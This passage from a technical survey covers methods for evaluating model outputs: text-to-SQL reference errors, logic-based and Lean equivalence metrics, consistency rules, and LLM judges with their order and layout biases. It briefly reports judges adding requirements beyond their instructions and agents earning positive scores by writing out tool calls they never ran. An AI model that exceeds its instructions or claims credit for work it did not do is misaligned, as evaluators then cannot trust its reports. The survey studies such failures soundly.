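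These percentages don't mean that half of all verdicts were wrong, because a flawed query can still return the right result, and a system may interpret an ambiguous question the way the annotator did. Other auditors also count fewer errors. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's full development set, or about 27 percent.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from the full development set and corrected 48 of them. They then tested 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers went from wrong to right and 8 went from right to wrong, so about a quarter of the verdicts changed. Some systems moved a long way in the ranking:

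| System | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

On the corrected benchmark, the accuracy of CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent, because many answers originally marked wrong were correct. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query turned a failure into a pass, and in five of those the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56 to 52 percent. In two cases, it had made the same mistake with duplicates as the annotators, and the original benchmark had counted its wrong answers as correct.

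With only 100 questions, a gap of a few points between two systems can easily be chance, so the exact ranks are uncertain. The corrections also made 19 questions clearer, which may have helped some systems more than others. But the overall result is hard to dismiss, because the ranking on the original 100 questions agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (a correlation of 0.85) and poorly with the ranking on the corrected questions (0.32).

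Execution accuracy therefore inherits every error in the reference that affects the result. A system could only get a perfect score on the original questions by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Unit tests have the same weakness if the person who wrote them misunderstood the task. Better test data doesn't fix this, because a richer database can make a correct query's result differ from a wrong reference's result more often.

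Language models may be more useful for finding such errors than for giving the final verdict. The model in the audit found 138 of the 161 faulty questions that experts had already listed, as well as many new ones. People confirmed 83 percent of its reports on BIRD, at a cost of 44 cents per question. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found that one of its judges caught every reference error that the researchers had identified in BIRD's financial questions. According to the same study, judges can add requirements that aren't in their instructions, so a person still has to confirm what they report.

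### Scoring queries without a reference

When a text-to-SQL system is in everyday use, nobody has written a correct query for each new question to compare against. The simplest remaining check is whether the generated query runs. Like checking JSON against a schema, this catches broken output but not a query that names the wrong department or omits a condition.

A second option is to generate several queries for the same question, run them, and count how many return the same result. Dave and colleagues describe this as a strong signal of confidence, although it takes more time and computing power. If eight of ten queries agree, the answer is more likely to be right than if only three do. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12 could produce ten matching wrong answers.

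*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) compares the query with the question instead. A language model lists the conditions, calculations and groupings the question calls for, then those in the query. The query gets up to 5 points for having the right conditions and up to 5 for the model's overall verdict. The system turns the total into a percentage and multiplies it by 1, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the model's confidence.

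Suppose a user asks for total spending in China in 2023, and the query leaves out the year. The query gets 3 points because it includes only some of the requested conditions. If the verdict is "potentially incorrect", it gets 2 more. With high confidence, the score is 50 percent, which is low enough for the system to recommend a human review. Developers can also list conditions that are acceptable even if the user didn't ask for them, such as a filter that excludes deleted records.

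Under this formula, a query with the right conditions but the wrong calculation can get 5 points for the conditions and 0 for the verdict. Its score is 50 percent if the model is confident that the query is incorrect, but drops to 25 percent if the model is unsure, even though doubt about a negative verdict shouldn't lower the score. The system also assumes that every table and column in the query exists, so a query with an invented column could get full marks but fail when run.

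Arif and Singh report average scores of 82.1 to 91.3 for three text-to-SQL systems. They say they used developers' judgments to set the confidence thresholds, but they don't report how often the final scores agreed with those judgments. A company could measure agreement on its own queries by having people check a random sample, including some with high scores. Even before that check, a sudden fall in the average score would be a useful warning, as long as users keep asking roughly the same kinds of questions.

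## Testing logical and arithmetic consistency

An evaluator can run a database query but can't run a reference sentence from an expense policy, such as "All invoices over 500 euros need approval".

| Candidate | Same meaning? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invoices over 500 euros need approval | No | 0.809 | 6/7 = 0.857 |
| Every invoice above 500 euros requires approval | Yes | 0 | 3/7 = 0.429 |

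The evaluator has to compare what the sentences mean to catch the wrong candidate. Checking whether an output is internally consistent is a separate test that needs no reference. If an invoice lists three items at 40, 35 and 25 euros and gives the total as 110, the evaluator can tell that something is wrong without seeing the correct invoice.

### Entailment models

An entailment model is a neural network that takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A test for equal meaning has to run the model in both directions. The candidate "An invoice for 800 euros needs approval" follows from the reference above, but the reference doesn't follow from it, so the candidate has left something out. If the reference follows from the candidate but not the reverse, the candidate contains a claim that the reference doesn't support.

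Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tested models that check factual consistency on 373 news sentences, each paired with one true and one false summary sentence. Guessing would rank the true sentence higher 50 percent of the time. Two general entailment models did so 64.1 and 67.6 percent of the time, and a model trained to detect factual errors did so 70 percent of the time. A method that generates questions about the summary and compares its answers with those from the source reached 72.1 percent. All these models are old, and current ones probably do much better.

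Older and newer classifiers share some weaknesses. They predict a label without proving it, and the label alone doesn't show which part of the sentence is wrong. They also have no separate step for addition, which is a problem when checking whether "the items cost 100 euros in total" follows from a list of prices.

### Translating a sentence into logic

A more exact approach is to translate both sentences into first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and the relations between them. In the invoice example, "invoices over 500 euros" are things with two properties, so the translation is Invoice(x) ∧ Over500(x), where ∧ means "and". "Need approval" becomes NeedsApproval(x). The word "all" means that anything with the first two properties also has the third. With ∀ for "for all" and → for "if … then", the reference becomes:

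∀x ((Invoice(x) ∧ Over500(x)) → NeedsApproval(x))

The version with "no" needs one more symbol, ¬ for "not":

∀x ((Invoice(x) ∧ Over500(x)) → ¬NeedsApproval(x))

A solver, a program that searches for situations in which formulas are true, can now compare the two by looking for a case where one is true and the other false. An 800-euro invoice that needs approval is such a case, so these formulas aren't equivalent. When a solver proves that no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent. It may also run out of time before settling the question.

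The formulas don't contradict each other, because both are true if there are no invoices over 500 euros. The solver will report a contradiction only if the evaluator adds the assumption that at least one such invoice exists.

Calculating BLEU on the formulas instead of the sentences doesn't help. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, made known changes to correct formulas and measured the scores. These are the results for 1,000 formulas from a dataset called MALLS:

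| Change | Changes the logic? | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "for all" and "there is" | Yes | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Swap "and" and "or" | Yes | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Add or remove "not" | Yes | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Replace descriptive names with letters | No | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

All three metrics penalise the harmless change most. Even so, Thatikonda and colleagues found that, of the individual metrics, BERTScore came closest to matching a language model judge's ranking of GPT-4o's translations.

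A different difficulty for solvers is that one sentence can have several correct translations. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) give three for "Every student passed some exam". One uses a relation between students and exams, Passed(x, y), another uses a single property, PassedSomeExam(x), and a third includes grades. A solver treats the predicates as unrelated symbols, so it can't establish that the formulas mean the same. Brunello and colleagues therefore recommend giving the translator a fixed list of symbols with their meanings and using logical equivalence as the only measure.

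### Partial credit from a prover

An equivalence check is all or nothing, so a formula missing one detail scores the same as nonsense. An older graded score, LE, measures how often two formulas agree across combinations of true and false values for their parts. It doesn't account for "for all" and "there is", and in the MALLS test it stayed at 0.99 after the swap.

*Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) gives partial credit by testing many small consequences. For "Every car has a black, round wheel", its program derives statements that follow from the reference, such as "every car has a wheel" and "every car has a black wheel", and a correct candidate must imply all of them. The program also creates statements that are stronger than the reference, such as "everything has a black, round wheel", and a correct candidate must imply none of them. A theorem prover checks whether the candidate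 implies each statement. If the candidate leaves out "black", it implies three of the five required statements and none of the forbidden ones, so recall is 3/5, precision is 1, and the score, their F1, is 0.75.

They tested the score on 372 formulas:

| Candidate compared with the reference | Prover-based score | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same logic in a different notation | 1.00 | 0.485 | 0.872 |
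| Claims slightly more | 0.929 | 0.396 | 0.815 |
| Leaves out a detail | 0.442 | 0.315 | 0.729 |
| Breaks the basic structure, for example "some" for "all" | 0.052 | 0.397 | 0.822 |

BLEU and BERTScore are higher for the output with the broken logical structure than for the one missing a detail, because replacing a quantifier changes one symbol, while dropping a detail removes several.

The test favours the new score somewhat, since its designers also chose the errors, but the result was similar for kinds of error that the forbidden statements don't imitate. The evidence from real translations is weaker because the sample had only ten incorrect ones. The chance that a correct translation scored above an incorrect one was 0.84 for the prover-based score, 0.71 for BLEU and 0.67 for BERTScore. One translation with "if and only if" in place of "if" got a perfect score because no forbidden statement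 covered that error.

### FOLBench

Siddiqi (2026), in *FOLBench*, applies logical forms to open-ended answers. A small language model first translates the answer and the reference into first-order logic, unless the user supplies the formulas. A parser then turns each formula into a tree and the tree into a graph, with nodes for properties, relations, objects, variables and logical operators. The program compares the two graphs in six ways and adds a weighted total:

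| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Predicate-argument alignment | Which objects belong to each property or relation |
| Quantifier scope similarity | How much of the formula each "for all" or "there is" covers |
| Variable binding consistency | Which quantifier each variable belongs to |
| Canonicalised logical equivalence | Whether the graphs are identical after standard rewriting |
| Tree edit distance | How many node changes turn one graph into the other |
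| Hungarian similarity | How well the nodes match in the best possible pairing |

The equivalence score accepts rewordings such as "not (A and B)" for "not A or not B", but only those that its rewriting rules cover, whereas a prover can search for any proof.

The alignment score has a more basic problem. According to the paper, it detects swapped arguments, as in Parent(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Alice). But the printed formula is:

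Alignment = (arguments in both relations) / (arguments in the reference relation)

Both relations contain Alice and Bob, so the score is a perfect 2/2. The scope formula has a similar gap, because it doesn't check whether a quantifier is "for all" or "there is". The software may include these checks even though the formulas don't.

Siddiqi ran FOLBench on 2,836 sentence pairs labelled as equivalent or not, and on 15,000 pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One equivalent pair is "If Alan is little, then the crocodile is not small" and "Alan isn't little or a crocodile isn't small". Siddiqi grouped pairs with similar scores separately for each label, so the groups can't show whether the scores separate one label from another, which users need to know.

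The paper lists errors that word-overlap and embedding-based metrics should miss, such as "Someone loves everyone" for "Everyone loves someone". ROUGE-1 is indeed 1 for that pair, but the paper also lacks BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore results for its test pairs. Nor does it report the strong correlation with expert judgments promised in its abstract. The case for FOLBench over the older metrics is plausible but so far untested.

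### Errors in the translation

The main weakness of all these methods is that the translation into logic may be wrong, so the score can reflect the translator's errors instead of the answer's. If the translator writes NeedsApproval for one sentence of a pair and RequiresApproval for the other, a correct answer fails. If it drops "only" from both, two different rules can become the same formula, and a wrong answer passes. A translator that gets 90 percent of sentences right would get both sentences of a pair right only 81 percent of the time, if its errors were independent.

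FOLBench's recommended translator averaged an LE score of 0.788 on FOLIO, a dataset of expert-written formulas, compared with 0.855 for GPT-4. Because LE ignores quantifiers, these scores don't measure the share of correct translations. Siddiqi manually removed 33 pairs from the first test set and 488 from the second because the translator had invented content. Siddiqi doesn't report how many of the remaining translations were correct.

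Suo and Emami measured the errors more directly. Their audit of 434 translations by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B confirmed 29 errors, or about 7 percent. An expert checked only 121 of them, including every translation that a language model had flagged, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. When the models could choose their own symbols, more than 70 percent of the translations used names that differed from the reference. The program marks a translation as outside its scope if it can't match the names. With the reference symbols in the prompt, every name matched. The references also had errors in 16 of 150 cases.

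### Statements written in Lean

The translation problem takes another form when the output is itself a formal statement. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step of a proof. Before checking a proof, Lean checks that the statement is type-correct, meaning that its parts fit together, much as a schema check does for JSON. A statement can pass this check and still express a different theorem from the one intended.

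*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three formal versions of "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". The first adds the unstated assumption that the set isn't empty, and is correct. The second omits this assumption and is false for the empty set. The third requires only that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two can be the same point. All three are type-correct, and a prover can prove the third.

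Such errors were common in recent systems. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 298 type-correct translations by a specialised model. Only 59.5 percent were right on one set of problems and 52.7 percent on another. One translation named a polynomial that didn't exist. Lean treated the name as a variable, so the statement claimed that every polynomial is irreducible (impossible to factor).

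*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for a GPT-5.2 agent translating 227 textbook statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations, but only 57.7 percent also passed a check of meaning by two language models. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of the 67 translations that failed this check. Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a later review found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it partly reviewed its own work.

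If a correct Lean statement exists as a reference, a prover can try to derive each statement from the other. BEq, a widely used version of this test, restricts the steps in the proof and requires it to use the other statement. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ASSESS*, compared BEq with BLEU on 1,247 pairs labelled by experts. The pairs come from two collections of problems, miniF2F and ProofNet:

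| Problems | Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | BLEU | 82.3% | 73.9% | 69.0% | 0.26 |
| miniF2F | BEq | 98.6% | 45.8% | 59.5% | 0.29 |
| ProofNet | BLEU | 72.3% | 43.9% | 57.2% | 0.18 |
| ProofNet | BEq | 98.8% | 32.8% | 60.3% | 0.28 |

BEq is almost always right when it accepts a statement, but it misses more than half of the correct ones because it can't find a proof. BLEU has higher accuracy on miniF2F, but accepting every pair would have been more accurate than any method in the study, since about 74 percent of the pairs were equivalent, judging from the figures. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is higher for BEq on both sets, even though BLEU had the advantage of a pass mark tuned on the same pairs.

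Better provers will find more of the missing proofs, but they will also prove equivalence between statements that mean different things. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, because a prover can prove each one without using the other. Any two theorems therefore pass a test that requires only a proof in each direction. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model asked only for a valid proof could prove both directions for about two in five pairs that differed in meaning.

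Li and colleagues accept a proof only if it turns one statement into the other through permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or replacing an expression with one that Lean's library lists as equal. On 1,303 pairs, their search program accepted no wrong pairs and found 65.6 percent of the equivalent ones. BEq+, a version of BEq that replaces the language model with a fixed procedure, had a precision of 95.8 percent and a recall of 61.8 percent. In a separate test, Li and colleagues let a language model write the proofs and checked the steps afterwards. Recall rose from 65.4 to 81.1 percent, and again no wrong pairs were accepted. The method still accepts a candidate that copies a mistake in the reference.

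### Rules that need no reference

Many errors break a rule that holds for every correct output. On a simple invoice, the items must add up to the total, so 40, 35 and 25 require a total of 100. A contract's end date must come after its start date, and the percentages of a whole must add up to 100. A program can check such rules directly in a JSON record.

Simple sum rules can reject correct figures. Three equal shares rounded to whole percentages add up to 99, so the check needs a tolerance of about half a point for each rounded figure. If people could choose several answers in a survey, the percentages can correctly add up to more than 100. An invoice total can differ from the sum of its line items because of tax or a discount.

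A failed consistency check doesn't show which value is wrong. If the line items a model extracts from an invoice add up to 100 but the total it extracts is 110, the total may be wrong or an item may be missing. The mistake may also be in the original invoice, in which case a model that copies the invoice accurately fails the check, and one that changes the total to 100 passes.

Rules written as sentences can conflict too, and a solver can find conflicts that no comparison of two sentences would reveal:

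- All invoices over 500 euros need approval.
- Invoices from Acme never need approval.
- Invoice 48213 is from Acme and is for 800 euros.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. A solver given all three as formulas will report that no situation satisfies them. Brunello and colleagues describe how it can also pick out a conflicting subset, which helps locate a contradiction in a long policy. This check needs no reference, but the translation into logic must be correct.

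Passing every rule doesn't make an output true. Suppose the correct invoice has a desk for 40 euros, a lamp for 35 and a chair for 25:

| Desk | Lamp | Chair | Total | Adds up? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 25 | 110 | No | No |
| 35 | 40 | 25 | 100 | Yes | No |
| 80 | 70 | 50 | 200 | Yes | No |

The second row swaps two prices and the third doubles everything. Similarly, a contract whose start and end dates are both a year late still has its dates in the right order.

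## Using language models as judges

Strict comparisons reject some correct answers, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every harmless variation. Many evaluators therefore use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or compare outputs. It can recognise many of these variations without a rule, such as a field called "client" instead of "customer", the same amount given in millions instead of billions, or a table with the same data in a different layout. Judges that compare database queries rely on the same ability.

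### How a judge works

The prompt contains the task, the candidate and a rubric (a written scoring guide). It may also contain a reference answer or the source data. In *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025), the judge scores summaries of scientific papers on nine qualities, such as correctness and completeness. The prompt explains the task and the judge's role, defines the quality being scored, and describes what each score from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) means. The judge returns its rating and a reason in JSON.

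Other judges compare two candidates and choose the better one. They don't have to decide between scores of 3 and 4, but the result is only relative, so they still choose one of two invoices when both have the wrong total.

Researchers check judges against human ratings, but overall agreement can mislead. If 95 of 100 outputs are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95 percent of the time. It is more informative to report separately the share of right outputs the judge accepts and the share of wrong outputs it rejects. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) does this for questions about tables. Its judge accepted 95.8 percent of the correct answers and rejected 98 percent of the incorrect ones.

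For graded scores, researchers often use Spearman's coefficient, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. *The Power of Order* (2026) reports a value of about 0.85 between a judge's scores and human ratings of 500 answers about tables, clearly higher than for ROUGE-L. Both judges had an easy version of the task, though, because the first compared a short answer with the correct one and the second didn't have to read the table.

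### Radiology reports

Radiology reports are a harder case because one word can put a finding on the wrong side of the body. Suppose the reference is "There is a small left pleural effusion and no pneumothorax ." This means the patient has a little fluid around the left lung and no air around either lung.

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right" instead of "left" | No | 0.702 | 0.91 |
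| "large" instead of "small" | No | 0.702 | 0.91 |
| "a pneumothorax" instead of "no pneumothorax" | No | 0.742 | 0.91 |
| There is no pneumothorax but a little pleural fluid on the left . | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to list the errors in a report instead of grading it as a whole. For the training examples, GPT-4 compared 100,000 pairs of reports. The model counts six kinds of error:

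- a finding that isn't in the reference;
- a missing finding;
- a wrong location;
- a wrong severity;
- a comparison with an earlier scan that isn't in the reference;
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan.

It also separates errors that could change a patient's treatment from minor ones. A program then calculates the score:

GREEN = (matched findings) / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

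If nothing matches, the score is 0. In the first candidate above, the absence of a pneumothorax matches and the effusion has the wrong location, so GREEN should be 1/2. The list of errors also shows a developer what to fix.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *RadOT-Eval*, use a language model only to extract the findings. Llama-3.3-70B turns each report into JSON records with fields for the finding, its anatomy, its polarity (present or absent), its severity, any change since the last scan and several other attributes. A program then calculates how badly each reference finding fits each candidate finding:

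Cost = 0.25 × finding + 0.20 × anatomy + 0.40 × polarity + 0.15 × wording

Each part of the mismatch score runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch. If the extracted locations are "left pleura" and "right pleura", the two effusions differ completely in anatomy and share three of five distinct words, so their score is 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.26. Pairing the effusion with the absent pneumothorax would score at least 0.80. A method called optimal transport finds the matching with the lowest total score and can partly match one finding to several others.

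The program compares severity, certainty, change since the last scan and the remaining attributes only after it has matched the findings. If change counted towards the matching, the program might not pair an opacity (a cloudy area) that "has improved" with the same opacity described as "unchanged", and the contradiction would be harder to spot. A regression then turns the mismatches into a predicted risk of error. A larger mismatch can never lower the predicted risk, and a reviewer can trace a high risk to the pair of findings behind it.

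Both studies measured agreement with experts' error counts. The first column below covers 200 reports and the second covers a different set of 100. Both columns show absolute values, because a good quality score falls as errors rise.

| Metric | 200 reports, Kendall's τ | 100 reports, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 | 0.57 |
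| GREEN's error count | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| RadOT-Eval | – | 0.72 |

(RadOT-Eval has no result in the first column because Liu and colleagues used those reports to develop it.)

GREEN's score is only slightly ahead of ROUGE-L's, and their confidence intervals overlap. Its error count did much better on the first set, almost matching the agreement among the radiologists (0.81). On the second set it fell to 0.30, which is worrying. This is partly because the second count left out minor errors, but even against the experts' count of significant errors it reached only 0.38.

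The number of findings in the reference report had, by itself, a correlation of 0.47, higher than that of BLEU or BERTScore, probably because a longer report gives a system more chances to make mistakes. Removing this number from RadOT-Eval barely changed its result, so the method measures more than length. For clinically significant errors, RadOT-Eval's correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.43 for GREEN. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of the reports without such an error, it catches 40 percent of the reports with one. That may be good enough for comparing systems during development, but not for approving a patient's report.

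Liu and colleagues also report that RadOT-Eval assigned a higher risk to a report with inserted errors than to its clean version 99 percent of the time. This is weak evidence because each clean version was identical to its reference, so BLEU would also pass nearly all of these tests.

Location remains difficult for both methods. Ostmeier and colleagues identify it as GREEN's weakest category, and Liu and colleagues list better handling of left and right as future work. Newer judges have other weaknesses. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) inserted errors into reports and found that judges caught most false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. Most judges also counted too many errors in reports where experts had found fewer than six, and too few where experts had found more.

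### Should a judge compare numbers?

Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues (2025), in *RUST-BENCH*, use a judge for a task that involves arithmetic. Their benchmark has 7,966 questions about long tables of basketball games and research grants. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the reference on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect match or the same number |
| 4 | Very close, with an error under 5 percent |
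| 3 | Mostly correct, with an error under 10 percent |
| 2 | Partly correct, with an error under 30 percent |
| 1 | Mostly incorrect, with some relevant information |
| 0 | Completely incorrect or irrelevant |

An answer counts as correct if the judge gives it at least 4. On the grant questions, the best model scored 48.1 percent by exact match and 54.1 percent by the judge. Some of the difference is presumably correct answers in other words, which exact match rejects. But the scale also counts some wrong answers as correct. If a team scored 102 points and the model answers 98, the error is 3.9 percent, so the answer can pass.

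One result suggests that the judge also rejected correct answers. For GPT-4o-mini with a few examples in the prompt, exact match was 37.9 percent and the judge score was 36.7. An exact match should always get a 5, so the judge score shouldn't be lower than the exact-match score. Unless the table has a misprint, the judge must have rejected some answers identical to the reference.

Code would avoid that error, and it could apply whatever tolerance suits the quantity. The judge is more useful before the comparison, for example in working out that "two days later" means 2 days. A finance judge in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) already does this step. Its prompt has the judge put the value and its unit in separate JSON fields, but also has it work out whether the relative error is within 1 percent, which a line of code could do instead.

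### Order, length and layout

Judges can also react to things unrelated to quality. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by damaging good texts and asking it which version was better. The changes included altering numbers, deleting names, shuffling sentences and adding repetition. The model judged each of 100 pairs per language twice, with the order of the two versions reversed the second time.

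In English, the judge chose the better text 81.5 percent of the time, but only 63 of the 100 pairs got the same verdict in both orders. If there were no ties, the published figures imply that it chose the first text both times in 22 pairs and the second both times in 15. These opposite preferences largely cancel out, so the average preference for the first position was small even though order changed the verdict in more than a third of pairs. The figures also imply that the judge never chose the worse text in both orders. Accepting a verdict only when it was the same in both orders would therefore have removed every mistake, but left 37 pairs undecided. In Swahili, fewer than half of the pairs got the same verdict in both orders.

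Length had less effect. The judge preferred the padded text 7.5 percent of the time in English and 25 percent in Hindi. The test used only ten original texts per language and one small judge, so these figures illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of its size in current models.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested larger models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three of four benchmarks, changes in layout, such as blank lines or extra spaces, reduced the judges' reliability more than changes in wording did. The judges were fairly stable when giving yes-or-no verdicts on harmful content, but much less stable when grading school essays from 1 to 6. After a paraphrase, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected essay grade only 40 percent of the time.

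That comparison slightly disadvantages the essay judges, because matching one of six grades is harder than matching one of two. Their average error was less than half a grade. Each benchmark also had only 10 to 16 texts, so 40 percent is probably four essays out of ten.

### Wrong numbers that judges miss

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 mathematical solutions with correct answers, edited each one in four ways, and had three judges accept or reject the reasoning. The smallest of the three judges, R1-distill, has 8 billion parameters.

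| Change to the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. The two larger judges usually rejected wrong final answers, but accepted more of them when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly check whether the reasoning and the answer agree. That can't be all they check, since DeepSeek V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the wrong answers that agreed with the reasoning.

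Some of the altered numbers may have been in side remarks that didn't affect the result, which a reasonable judge could overlook. None of the judges was a leading company's flagship model either. *C2-Faith* (2026) had much better results with OpenAI's o4-mini, which detected 93 to 95 percent of steps in which a single quantity or sign had changed. The task may explain part of the difference, because o4-mini was looking for a faulty step, while the other judges judged whole solutions.

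Financial documents are closer to the outputs that companies need to check. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that recent models had serious difficulty detecting errors in them, including claims about growth that contradict a table elsewhere in the document. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests error detection by changing one figure in a consistent financial statement by between 0.5 and 20 percent. One version rounds the new figure like the others, because a stray decimal would reveal the error without any arithmetic.

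A test should also include changes that a judge ought to ignore, because a judge that lowers its score for every change can't separate errors from harmless edits. *TabReX* (2025) makes 12 altered versions of each of 710 tables. Some convert units or reorder rows, which keeps the data the same, while others swap values or delete columns. Tests should also account for the severity of errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) assigns its inserted errors to four levels of potential harm and compares six judges with a rule-based checker.

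A judge needs specialist knowledge to detect some errors. Geiger and colleagues decided against using a judge for their sewing instructions because they doubted that language models had enough knowledge of sewing. In the radiology study, extra training on medical text brought one model's count of significant errors closer to the radiologists' average, reducing the difference from 2.62 to 1.54 on reports with about seven such errors each. The same kind of training made almost no difference for a smaller model.

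### Giving the judge a smaller job

One way to reduce these problems is to give the model a narrower task, as GREEN does. Two radiologists chose the better of two reports for each of 100 scans, and Ostmeier and colleagues kept the pairs on which both radiologists agreed. GPT-4 matched the radiologists' choice 23 percent of the time when it picked a report directly, and 68 percent when it listed the errors and the GREEN formula calculated the scores. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit. Random choices would match about half the time, so 23 percent suggests that something else went wrong, such as GPT-4 often declining to choose.

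*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) criticises judges as unstable but still uses one for a narrowly defined task. The judge checks whether an error inserted into a medical answer is of the intended type, could affect the patient's care and fits the sentence grammatically. Programs and clinicians also check the results.

Separating answer extraction from comparison narrows the judge's task further. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a judge for cybersecurity questions first extracts the final answer. One model named the correct type of software flaw while reasoning, then contradicted itself and never settled on an answer. The judge recorded that there was no answer, whereas a keyword search would have given credit. Across 486,620 calls, at least 99.99 percent of the judge's responses were valid JSON, so a program could do the comparison.

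Code can also flag doubtful verdicts. *OmniStepBench* (2026) evaluates AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Its fixed rules pick out suspicious positive scores, and a second model checks them against the record of the agent's actions. The second model rejected 143 scores, many of them for agents that were stuck in a loop or had written out a tool call without running it.

### Correcting for known errors

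A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of a system's overall accuracy if its error rates are known. Let q be the share of outputs the judge accepts, s the share of right outputs it accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs it accepts. People label a sample to estimate s and f. Then:

True share of right outputs = (q − f) / (s − f)

The judge for table questions has s = 0.958 and f = 0.02. If it accepts 70 percent of a system's answers, the corrected accuracy is 0.68/0.938, or 72.5 percent, a small correction because the judge makes few errors.

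A judge with R1-distill's rates has s = 0.90 for unedited solutions and f = 0.71 for wrong final answers. If it accepts 80 percent, the estimate is 47 percent, but at 82 percent the estimate rises to 58 percent. The formula still works on average, but the judge separates right from wrong so poorly that small random changes in its acceptance rate cause large changes in the estimate.

The error rates can also differ between kinds of output. For example, a judge may be good at names but poor at dates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimate and can use separate ones for different groups, though this doesn't show which individual outputs are wrong.

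### Learning a combination of metrics

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to choose and combine metrics. A language model first writes 17 task-specific judges, most of which score a single quality or follow a rubric. A search then selects 30 candidates from these judges and a collection of 48 existing metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE. The method puts the scores on a common scale and weights each metric in proportion to its correlation with the human ratings. It keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, recalculates the weights, and removes any newly written judge whose weight is negative.

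These are the correlations (Kendall's τ) with human ratings when Qwen3-32B was the judge:

| Task | Best existing metric | Ordinary judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

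AutoMetrics came first on every task, though sometimes by very little. Using more than about 80 human ratings brought little improvement. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, AutoMetrics failed on travel plans, with a correlation of −0.034 compared with 0.199 for an ordinary judge. That task had only 37 training examples, and with so few, a metric can fit the ratings by chance. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model work less well with another, so a team that changes its judge should repeat the process.

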